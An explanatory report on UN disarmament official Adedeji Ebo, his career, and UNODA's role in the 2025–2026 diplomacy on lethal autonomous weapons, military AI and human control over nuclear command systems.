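# Adedeji Ebo and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs on military AI and autonomous weapons

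## Who is Adedeji Ebo, and for whom does he speak?

Adedeji Ebo is a Nigerian political scientist and United Nations official. He is Director and Deputy to the High Representative, Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks between states. The office covers weapons from nuclear arms to rifles, and now also AI in the military domain, the UN's term for every military use of AI, from software that helps commanders pick targets to autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states dispute the exact definition. Ebo has spoken publicly about these weapons, notably in May 2025, but he spent most of his career on how civilians keep control of armies and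 police.

### Career

Ebo has a first degree in international relations from Keele, a master's from the London School of Economics and a doctorate from Bayero University in Nigeria, according to *Dr Adedeji Ebo*, a profile from his visiting post at King's College London. He taught until 2003 at the Nigerian Defence Academy, where he headed the Department of Political Science and Defence Studies. He then joined what is now the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance (DCAF) and became the founding head of its Africa Programme.

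His field there was security sector reform, which means making a country's security institutions competent and answerable to civilians. The sector covers armies, police, intelligence services, courts and prisons, as well as the ministries and parliaments that are supposed to oversee them. One of his main cases was Liberia, which had just come out of 14 years of civil war.

In August 2008 the UN made him the first chief of the Security Sector Reform Unit in its peacekeeping department. He held the post until 2020, with periods as director of political affairs at UN offices in Mali, in Côte d'Ivoire and for West Africa and the Sahel. In March 2020 he moved to UNODA as Chief of its Conventional Arms Branch. The subject was familiar to him, since small arms in West Africa had been among his research interests for years.

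Ebo was promoted to Director and Deputy on 1 October 2022. The Quest Times, a news site, gave the day but not the year, which can be inferred from two other sources. According to a United Nations press release, Thomas Markram was still briefing the Security Council as Deputy earlier in 2022, and What's In Blue's *Ukraine* (2022), a preview of the Council's meetings on 27 October, gave Ebo the new title. He still held the post on 19 August 2026, when he visited the president of the Commission of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Abuja (ECOWAS, 2026). No sign of a successor had appeared by early December 2026, so he very probably still holds it.

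### What he has written about the control of force

The best source for Ebo's own views on armed force is a paper from before he joined the UN, *The Challenges and Opportunities of Security Sector Reform in Post-Conflict Liberia* (Ebo 2005). It starts from a distinction between the security of the state and what he calls the state of security, meaning how safe people in a society feel. A government can guard itself well while its citizens live in fear of its forces. Under President Charles Taylor, Liberia's police, staffed largely from his own militias, used their weapons indiscriminately on civilians.

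Ebo's main claim is therefore that reform has to make armed forces efficient and put them under democratic control. Efficiency without oversight, he wrote, is "a recipe for the brutalisation and oppression of the population". He thought the rebuilding of Liberia had so far focused almost entirely on efficiency.

Ebo argues that elected civilians should control the security services, and that this control should be divided among more than one office. He objected to a constitution that let the president both appoint the heads of the security services and control public money. He wanted parliament to check the executive, but the members of Liberia's transitional parliament, as he described it, owed their seats to the peace agreement rather than to elections. The parliament had few working telephones and no library, looters had taken the carpets, and its speaker was suspended for financial and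 administrative improprieties. The courts were no better off. Donors and the UN had focused on the police, while by one newspaper's count Liberia had only five judges for 22 circuit posts who were fit, available and not close to retirement.

Ebo was most doubtful about DynCorp, the private military company that won the contract to rebuild the Liberian army in 2005. No private firm had restructured a national army in West Africa before. Ebo argued that such companies answer to neither the people nor parliament, and that their employees are not subject to the military code of justice. The contract also suggested a short engagement, though he thought the work required a long-term commitment. He doubted that a firm that worked so opaquely could teach an army to be accountable. He proposed an oversight mechanism that would include ECOWAS, the US government and the International Committee of the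 Red Cross, among others.

In the preface, Ebo called the views in the paper "entirely mine". They concern armed people in one country, so nobody can infer a position on autonomous weapons from them. They do show that he tended to ask first who is accountable for the people with the guns.

Fifteen years later, Ebo was working inside the UN when he co-edited *The United Nations and Security Sector Reform* (Ebo and Hänggi, 2020), which has eighteen chapters by UN practitioners and outside experts. He wrote the conclusion and a chapter on national ownership, the principle that a country's own government and people should direct reform, and co-wrote three more. At a discussion of the book, he described the gaps between UN policy and practice (United Nations Peacekeeping, 2020). A notice at the front attributes the views to the authors and not to the UN. But in the preface the editors thank four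 senior UN officials for permission to publish, so the book needed clearance from Ebo's superiors despite the disclaimer. Nakamitsu, who would soon be his superior too, wrote one of the endorsements.

### What UNODA can and cannot do

UNODA's mandate, according to the United Nations' *Section 4 Disarmament*, the programme budget proposal for 2026, is to support "multilateral efforts" towards general and complete disarmament. States make those efforts, while the office's staff service the meetings, draft the Secretary-General's reports to governments, and give advice to delegations that want it. In *Between one and three million small arms in circulation in Nigeria*, an interview with the journalist Claire Mom for the news site TheCable, Ebo similarly described the work as providing expertise and practical support for negotiations and helping to bridge positions that are far apart.

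Much of this happens on request. In September 2024 Nigeria's national security adviser wrote to the Secretary-General to ask for technical help with a new national centre for small arms control. UNODA agreed, and Ebo went to Abuja in August 2025 to settle what help it would give. One result was a plan for a national survey of illicit weapons, to be led by the Nigerian centre with UNODA's support.

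The office has no vote in the bodies it serves, is not a party to treaty negotiations, and publishes nothing that binds a government. It also cannot investigate an accusation unless states have given it the means and the authority. Ebo had to acknowledge this last limit within a month of his promotion, when the Security Council met on 27 October 2022 at Russia's request to hear allegations about military biological activities in Ukraine. He told the Council that the UN was aware of no biological weapons programme there and, as UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) reported, that it had "neither the mandate nor the technical or operational capacity to investigate". That leaves the office with drafting and persuasion, which can still matter when diplomats are looking for wording everyone will accept.

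### The bodies it serves, and how they decide

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, which meets in Geneva. The name is a little misleading, because those who speak for states in the Group are delegates presenting their governments' positions. The Group can make recommendations, but only the treaty's members can adopt a new protocol.

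The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. It meets in New York each autumn, and every UN member can vote in it. The 2025 session opened with a general debate on all the items before the committee, according to the General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025). Sessions end with decisions on draft resolutions, and those that pass go to the full Assembly. An Assembly resolution can call for a report or convene negotiations, but it does not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

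The Disarmament Commission also includes every UN member. It deliberates in three-year cycles and makes recommendations on a small number of agreed topics, but it does not negotiate treaties.

The CCW, its Group of Governmental Experts and the Disarmament Commission all work by consensus, so a decision passes if no state formally objects, even if some dislike it. A single objection can block any decision, including the adoption of an agenda. In 2026 the Disarmament Commission failed to adopt its agenda, so it held no formal session and left its three-year cycle unfinished. Delegates met for an informal exchange of views instead.

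In the First Committee, a majority can pass a resolution, and opponents can only record their opposition. Defenders of consensus reasonably argue that an agreement on weapons achieves little if the states that own them stay outside it, and that the right to refuse gives those states a reason to take part. The same right also lets those states let the talks run for years without a result. Voting prevents a few states from blocking a decision, but it cannot make the losing side join a treaty. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within days the General Assembly adopted the text by a large majority, though several of the biggest arms exporters, including Russia and China, abstained.

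### Whose words?

Ebo sometimes addresses these bodies in his own post. On 27 January 2026, for example, UNODA (2026) announced his opening remarks at a conference in Accra on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Often he stands in for Nakamitsu. In *Remarks for the Open Debate of the United Nations Security Council*, Ebo (2025) presented the Secretary-General's report on small arms "on behalf of the High Representative".

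He also acts at times as Officer-in-Charge, the official who runs an office while its head is away. UNODA gave him that title in its list of statements for a Security Council briefing on 10 March 2026 about the resolution on Syria's chemical weapons, and in its 13 April entry for his speech to the Disarmament Commission. These arrangements were temporary, as Nakamitsu was giving speeches as High Representative again by the end of April and UNODA still listed her under that title on 1 June.

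The labels can differ even for a single speech. The cover of Ebo (2026), *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission Informal 2026 Substantive Session*, gives his ordinary title, but in the text he speaks on behalf of the High Representative, and UNODA's list has him as Officer-in-Charge. Yet he used the first person throughout, and said he was "compelled to express my profound disappointment" at the failure over the agenda. He may well have felt that disappointment, but it was also the position of the office he was representing, and he would have had to express it either way. It is safest to report such a sentence as something Ebo said on behalf of the High Representative.

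*Introductory Remarks at the High-Level Panel Event* (Ebo, 2026), delivered a month before that, shows more clearly whose views he was presenting. He attributed to Nakamitsu the judgment that current trends in armament are unsustainable, and quoted the Secretary-General on investing in peace. He told the audience he was there on Nakamitsu's behalf, though UNODA had listed him that day only as "ODA Director".

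Agreement between Ebo's speeches and Nakamitsu's is therefore weak evidence of what he believes, because an official who privately disagreed would read out much the same text. His absences are also hard to interpret. Nakamitsu sent the video message to the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2026, but that may only reflect who normally addresses which meeting. Joint documents need similar care, because their emphasis can differ from his own. ECOWAS's *Visit of Mr. Adedeji Ebo, director and deputy to the high representative* (2025), a communiqué issued with UNODA's regional centre for Africa, lists AI and autonomous weapons among the topics discussed during his 2025 visit to Abuja. When Ebo described the same talks to Mom, he mentioned drones and the malicious use of information technology but did not name AI.

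Ebo's interviews reveal more of his own views, though he gives them under his official title. In *Deficit Has Stalled Disarmament Efforts*, he talked to Exclusive News about trust between states. In an interview with Mom, he presented some opinions as personal, saying that Nigeria should "in my view" take a leading part in disarmament. He also fully agreed with the African Union's disarmament envoy that Africa's guns will not fall silent until its governance improves, a view that recalls his Liberia paper. He urged Nigeria to do more on armed drones. Military AI came up once in the interview, in a list of subjects on which his office assists states.

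## What have Ebo and UNODA said about autonomous weapons, and what became of the 2026 treaty goal?

Ebo's clearest part in the debate over autonomous weapons came at a meeting in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. He spoke first, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), and again at the close. A video message from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, followed his opening remarks. Since 2023 Guterres had been calling on states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. States have not concluded one, and in November 2026 the members of the CCW could not agree even to start negotiations.

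### The New York consultations

UNODA, which organised the meeting, lists Ebo's opening as welcoming remarks on behalf of the High Representative, Nakamitsu. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) shows that she was opening a conference that day on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which is probably why Ebo stood in. His closing remarks are listed under his own title alone, so they are more likely to include his own views, though he was still speaking for UNODA. The listings give his role but none of his arguments, so we can't tell from them whether he favours a treaty or what he would put in one.

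Nakamitsu has spoken for the office in Geneva. UNODA's *High Representative Statements* credits her with the video message that opened the Group of Governmental Experts' work in March 2024, and the messages of March 2025 and March 2026 were also hers. No statement by Ebo to the Group has been found. The fullest account of the office's position therefore comes from Guterres, who heads the Secretariat it belongs to.

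The General Assembly called the New York meeting in resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024, which provided for two days of "open informal consultations" on a report by Guterres (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Delegates had nothing to decide, and they were to support the Group in Geneva by taking up matters it had not discussed in detail. The Assembly also urged the Group to finish its own work early, preferably by the end of 2025. It only noted Guterres's calls for a treaty, which in UN drafting is much weaker than endorsing them.

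Even so, three states voted against the resolution, with 166 in favour and 15 abstaining. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists the three as Belarus, North Korea and Russia. The Russian delegate had told the First Committee that the draft pursued an "unacceptable goal", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Russia also voted separately against the paragraphs that set up the consultations.

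Officials from 96 countries came to New York. Human Rights Watch counted at least two dozen among them that had never joined the CCW and so had no say in its decisions. The agenda was wider than in Geneva, where the Group works mainly on international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Delegates in New York also discussed police and border forces, which might use the same weapons in peacetime. Such use would fall under human rights law, which is stricter about when anyone may use force.

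Acheson (2025) reports in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* that most speakers in New York wanted a binding treaty. There was no vote, so "most" is an estimate by Acheson, who writes for Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for such a treaty. Votes in the General Assembly make the estimate believable.

The sharper disagreement in New York was over where to hold the talks. Acheson reported that Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any track "parallel" to the Group. Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025) lists France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom among them. Their worry was reasonable, because a rival forum might give the best-armed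 countries an excuse to leave Geneva. But Sierra Leone's foreign minister held that every UN member should help write the rules, whatever its size or technology. Egypt's delegates pointed out that the technology had moved far faster than the diplomacy.

### What Guterres asked for

In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked world leaders to open negotiations on a new legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, as Spoljaric recalled in the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025). The ICRC's recognised role as guardian of the law of war gives the appeal some authority, but neither the ICRC nor the Secretary-General can make states negotiate.

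Guterres gave his reasons at greater length in the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024, A/79/88), which delegates later discussed in New York. UNODA had asked every government for its views, and Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, report that 73 states and 33 civil society organisations responded.

Nearly all of the main text summarises what states had written, using phrases like "many States" and "the view was expressed". It gives few names and no counts, so readers can't use it to count how many states hold each position. Only the last six paragraphs give Guterres's own conclusions. He found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential, both for obeying the law and for holding someone responsible afterwards. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally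 repugnant", and he repeated the 2026 date. He also urged the CCW's members to finish the Group's work as soon as possible, and suggested informal consultations, which the Assembly later ordered.

In his message to those consultations, which appears in the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*, Guterres kept 2026 as the goal for a treaty. He thought the work in Geneva and elsewhere was "moving us in the right direction". About a year and a half remained, and nobody yet had a mandate to negotiate the treaty.

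### Ban some, regulate the rest

Guterres was asking for what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate all the others. Many states told him they supported this approach.

States proposed several criteria for deciding which weapons the ban should cover, such as being unable to tell soldiers from civilians or having effects that users cannot predict or limit. For other weapons, they suggested limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks. Some wanted a human to approve every decision to use force. Others proposed that a weapon switch itself off once it reached the limits of its mission.

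A treaty of this kind would probably allow, under rules, a warship gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, because it attacks objects, covers a small area for a short time, and can be turned off by the crew. Several states wanted to exclude such defensive systems from the definition, since navies and armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. The ban would cover a drone that searched a city for days and attacked people on criteria its operators could not predict.

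Guterres wanted to prohibit weapons that work without human control "and that cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. Read strictly, that covers only weapons that fail both tests, while many states wanted to ban weapons that failed either one. He also called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". That would rule out even weapons that an army could lawfully aim at enemy soldiers, which a two-tier treaty might only regulate. Only "several" states had asked to ban weapons designed to target people, so negotiators would have had to settle whether to include such a ban.

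Russia opposes additional restrictions on weapons that use AI. Its delegate spoke in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, where members review the treaty every few years. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to such weapons, that there were no "convincing arguments" for restricting them further, and that Russia expected them to reduce harm in war. The delegate added that human control mattered, but that each state should choose the form it takes.

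Russia is partly right about the law, and other governments have made the same point. An army may not use a weapon, autonomous or not, that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The Assembly reaffirmed the general rule in resolution 79/62. A new ban on unlawful weapons can therefore look redundant.

A treaty could add a common test for new weapons. Each government now reviews its own, with no rules on how to do so and no duty to publish the result. Two armies could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone, and outsiders might never find out. The treaty's rules for lawful weapons would also be more specific than current law, which sets no fixed limit on how long a machine may search for targets or over what area.

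Some states told Guterres that autonomous weapons might be more precise and would avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Some of these weapons could plausibly reduce harm in some places, but the Russian delegate offered no data to show this, and Guterres based his conclusions on what governments wrote to him rather than on weapons trials. Even if they do reduce harm, that is not an argument against the two-tier approach as a whole, because a precise weapon could stay in use within limits.

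It does weigh against a ban on all machines that target people, because a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if such machines really killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Better engineering will not settle the disagreement, because several states answer that delegating the decision to kill a human being is wrong in itself, whatever the casualty figures.

Russia's position is weakest on human control. Its delegate accepted that control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but left each state to define it. A government could then count an operator's approval as human control even if the operator spent one second on each target and had no time to check anything. Several states had warned Guterres about this kind of nominal input. If control is a condition of lawful use, there is a strong case for states to agree on what counts as control.

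### The experts' report

Since 2024, the Group of Governmental Experts had been working under a mandate to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty. The group met for ten days a year over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a draft text throughout the talks.

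The Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, eight months after the Assembly's preferred date. In den Bosch described the agreed elements to the preparatory meeting the following week, according to the UN transcript. They begin with a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons for the purposes of the CCW, a significant step after states had argued over definitions for a decade. They affirm that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations. Humans must exercise enough control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and the text specifies how. Other elements cover responsibility, accountability and reducing risks over a weapon's whole life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and likely effects.

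In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". The delegate said that a few delegations, which he or she did not name, had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. Austria still accepted the remaining elements as a solid basis and wanted negotiations on a protocol to start from them. The delegate warned that "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve any of the issues the Group had left open.

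Russia also welcomed the report but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Its delegate wanted the Group to remain "a forum for discussions". The British delegate praised the consensus and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not call for a protocol. Everyone who spoke in those first exchanges could support the report, partly because it did not commit them to any next step.

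### A vote in New York and a veto in Geneva

The First Committee voted again on 29 October 2026, on a resolution calling on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. Israel and the United States had not opposed resolution 79/62 two years earlier, which only called for consultations.

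By then the 2026 goal could no longer be met, and the question was whether negotiations would at least begin. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the Review Conference's committee on autonomous weapons, had circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. Løvold reported that it provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

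The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Magnus Løvold openly wants a treaty, but he closely traces the changes in the wording, which decided the outcome.

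By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the usual sign that states have not agreed on them. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what it meant. Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night. The protocol became an instrument with the presumption of a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

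At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. On 21 November, states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

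Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, saying they gradually weakened the text during the week, but in his account of the last hours only Russia refused. Delegates in the corridors said the Russian head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, confirms that the conference of 128 states parties produced no specific mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

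Delegates would negotiate a text under either mandate, but the mandates differ in whether that text is assumed to be legally binding. A protocol binds the states that consent to it. Under a mandate to negotiate one, delegates would have assumed from the start that they were writing law, and a state that wanted only guidelines would have had to argue for that change. An "instrument" can be a protocol, but it can also be a political declaration or a list of good practices, so supporters of a treaty must now win agreement on legal force as well as on content.

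Under Schialer's version, Russia or the United States could still have joined the negotiations and vetoed the protocol at the end. The new mandate is also a slight advance on the Group's previous one, at least on paper, because states are now to produce an instrument and not just elements for one. But the Group spent three years on the elements, and the states that resisted a treaty in November can keep resisting one without ever having to reject a finished text.

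## What do they say about military AI beyond autonomous weapons?

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI. Armed forces use AI to search surveillance footage, suggest targets and propose courses of action to commanders. A person still takes the last step in each case, which keeps these uses outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The General Assembly did not address them separately until December 2024. Since then, Guterres has published a report on them and states have met once in Geneva to exchange views, but nobody is negotiating rules.

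Ebo is not known to have given a speech at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began outside the UN. He mentioned military AI in passing in his interview with Mom, and his April 2026 speech to the Disarmament Commission, given on behalf of the High Representative, was about technology more broadly. The positions on this subject therefore come from Ebo's office and above all from Guterres.

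### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Suppose an army uses software to combine drone video, phone records and old intelligence files. The software marks a house as an enemy command post with 90 per cent confidence. An officer looks at the house and the score on a screen and presses "approve" after twenty seconds, and an aircraft destroys the house.

A human officer formally made the decision, but had no time to find out whether the phone had changed hands, whether the file was three years old or whether a family had moved in. In twenty seconds, a person can judge little more than whether the screen looks the way it usually does.

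Suppose the software produces 200 such recommendations a day. If the score is accurate, about 20 of them are wrong. At twenty seconds each, one officer gets through the list in a little over an hour. Checking each one properly might take fifteen minutes, or fifty hours for the whole list. The army would then need seven officers on eight-hour shifts, and it would lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

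Although the numbers above are invented, tools of this kind exist. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, describes military AI that proposes or executes strikes in seconds with limited human oversight. Robin Geiss directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is separate from UNODA. He told journalists in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

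Humanitarian law already requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target. It sets no minimum time for this, and an army could argue that slower checks were not feasible once the enemy had similar software. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the officer can blame the software's recommendation and the developer can point out that an officer approved it. Guterres raised this problem when he told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

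A treaty on autonomous weapons could cover the officer's case only if negotiators decided that a token approval does not count as human action. Even then, it would not cover intelligence analysis. Software that picks a hundred phone numbers out of a million for an analyst to look at strongly influences who ends up on a target list, and it may do so weeks before anyone fires a weapon. Geiss made a similar point about AI in early warning and reconnaissance. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes him as finding it "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

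None of this makes the software worse than what it replaces. A tired analyst with a paper map can also target the wrong house, and a program could warn the officer that there is a school next door. The problem is how much time and information the officer gets, which an army can decide for itself and outsiders can hardly check.

### Nuclear decisions

Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors that warn of an attack, the networks that carry the warning to a leader, and the links that carry orders back. AI could be used in this chain without having any part in the launch order, for instance to sort real missiles from false alarms. A president with ten minutes to respond to such a warning would be in much the same position as the officer with the house.

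In his June 2025 report, Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, make any decision on nuclear use. He repeated this to the Security Council that September, according to a United Nations transcript. Read narrowly, the appeal covers only the final decision and would still allow AI in warning systems. By November 2026 he had gone further, calling the integration of AI into the whole command chain a recipe for catastrophe, according to Xinhua.

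In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, voted against.

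In that vote, France, the United Kingdom and the United States probably objected more to the Assembly setting terms for their arsenals than to human control itself. In 2022 they had promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. But a government can reinterpret a unilateral promise without anyone else's agreement, and no outsider can inspect the software.

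### What states told Guterres, and what he concluded

In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked Guterres to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The resulting report is the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), document A/80/78. UNODA wrote to governments on 12 February 2025, and 31 states, not including the United States, answered by 11 April. Egypt was the only African state to reply, and Microsoft was the only company.

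More than twice as many states replied for the earlier report on autonomous weapons as for the newer report. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), take this as a sign that states have better developed positions on autonomous weapons, which seems right. The smaller number of replies also means that a phrase like "several States" in the newer report refers to states from a small and rather well-resourced group.

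States named speed as a chief advantage of AI, but the first concern they listed was the shrinking time for decisions. Many of the other benefits depend on AI detecting more than people can, such as by spotting threats in large amounts of data, tracking where civilians are, or helping investigators establish how civilians died. Some states thought AI could help inspectors verify arms control agreements and peacekeepers monitor ceasefires. They also mentioned bomb disposal, search and rescue, and routine work such as predicting when a vehicle will need repair.

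But states also feared that fast systems could turn a misunderstanding or a technical fault into a war, and that commanders would use force more readily. An enemy could corrupt the data a model learns from. Armed groups could get the same tools, and AI could help someone make a biological weapon. States also worried that people trust these systems too much. The summary links this tendency, known as automation bias, to poor operator training. Better training would help, but it would not give the officer in the example more time.

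States disagreed on remedies. Many wanted human control at all times, while others found terms such as "meaningful human control" too vague and feared they would hold back legitimate research. Some preferred a binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. Several rejected the idea of norms for "responsible" use because the idea had never won consensus.

Guterres gave his own conclusions in the last twelve paragraphs. He accepted that military AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error, which could also benefit civilians. He considered human responsibility and accountability the most serious challenge. He welcomed the Assembly's statement that international law applies to military AI, but added that "important questions on how the law applies remain to be resolved". He was worried about reported uses of AI in current wars, especially in densely populated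 areas. He also asked states to examine closely how civilian AI ends up in military use.

Guterres had set a date for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but on military AI in general he asked only for "a dedicated and inclusive process" at the UN, and for regional organisations to work on measures that build confidence between neighbours. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that military uses "must be clearly regulated" through legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards, but he again did not propose a general treaty. His caution made sense because "military AI" covers both selecting targets and managing spare parts, and no single set of rules would suit both.

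### Three days in Geneva

Resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, was the General Assembly's first on the subject. The Netherlands and South Korea put it forward. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, gives the vote as 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. A year later the same two countries put forward resolution 80/58, which passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues list Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against.

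The second resolution set up only three days of informal exchanges on Guterres's report. Even so, the US delegation objected that settling the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

UNODA organised the meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was open to all UN members, international organisations, the ICRC, researchers, campaigners and companies. At the meeting, China supported a new UN process and accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

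The most ambitious measure participants discussed was a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Others suggested that states exchange information or voluntarily pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The ban would address the problem of the officer's twenty seconds by removing the software, but it would also remove any benefit to civilians. The pledge sounds almost as strong, but a government could sign it and keep using its software, arguing that the software only recommends targets and officers decide.

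Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". But Russia submitted a working paper and said it could accept a dialogue if decisions needed consensus and all the major powers took part. It proposed holding the dialogue in the Disarmament Commission, where it would have had a veto. The Commission had failed to adopt an agenda only weeks before. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, since the United States had opposed the Commission's agenda item on emerging technologies.

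Most states wanted a new process open to every UN member, and many thought it should be an open-ended working group. Several thought the group should focus on a narrow topic, such as how to design responsible systems. One reason to wait was that the CCW's Review Conference would not decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons until November, after the First Committee had voted. Another was that small delegations already struggle to staff existing working groups. The meeting ended without agreement on measures. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the Assembly could do next.

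According to the UNODA page on the meeting, the office's remaining task was "a written factual summary" for the First Committee. Such a summary records what participants put forward, so UNODA could not use it to argue for a working group. A report by the Secretary-General, by contrast, can end with his own conclusions and recommendations, as A/80/78 does.

The Dutch and Korean resolution passed for a third year running in autumn 2026, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The article's keyword "structured dialogue" suggests that states chose something firmer than another informal exchange, though probably less than the working group many had wanted in June. A structured dialogue is still far from a mandate to negotiate rules.

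### REAIM and the smaller club

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies and researchers attend alongside governments, so officials can question the people who build the systems. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russian diplomats in Geneva called the summits "destructive" and described them as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

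Sixty-one countries endorsed the Seoul "Blueprint for Action", REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C*. The blueprint is a call for governments and companies to apply military AI responsibly throughout its life cycle and in line with international law. Neither it nor the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject are legally binding, so the two tracks differ much more in membership than in legal force.

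The REAIM Blueprint has 61 endorsements, far fewer than the 167 votes for resolution 80/58, but endorsing it was a larger commitment. States that voted for the resolution agreed to a three-day meeting, while those that endorsed the Blueprint accepted, at least politically, some principles for their own armed forces. REAIM can go further than the UN because unwilling states can stay out, but this also means it does little to restrain those states.

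Support for REAIM has weakened lately. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that fewer participants backed the A Coruña document than the earlier two, and that the document left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's expert commission. RSIS doubted that there would be another summit. At the June meeting in Geneva, Kenya then announced one for April 2027 in Nairobi.

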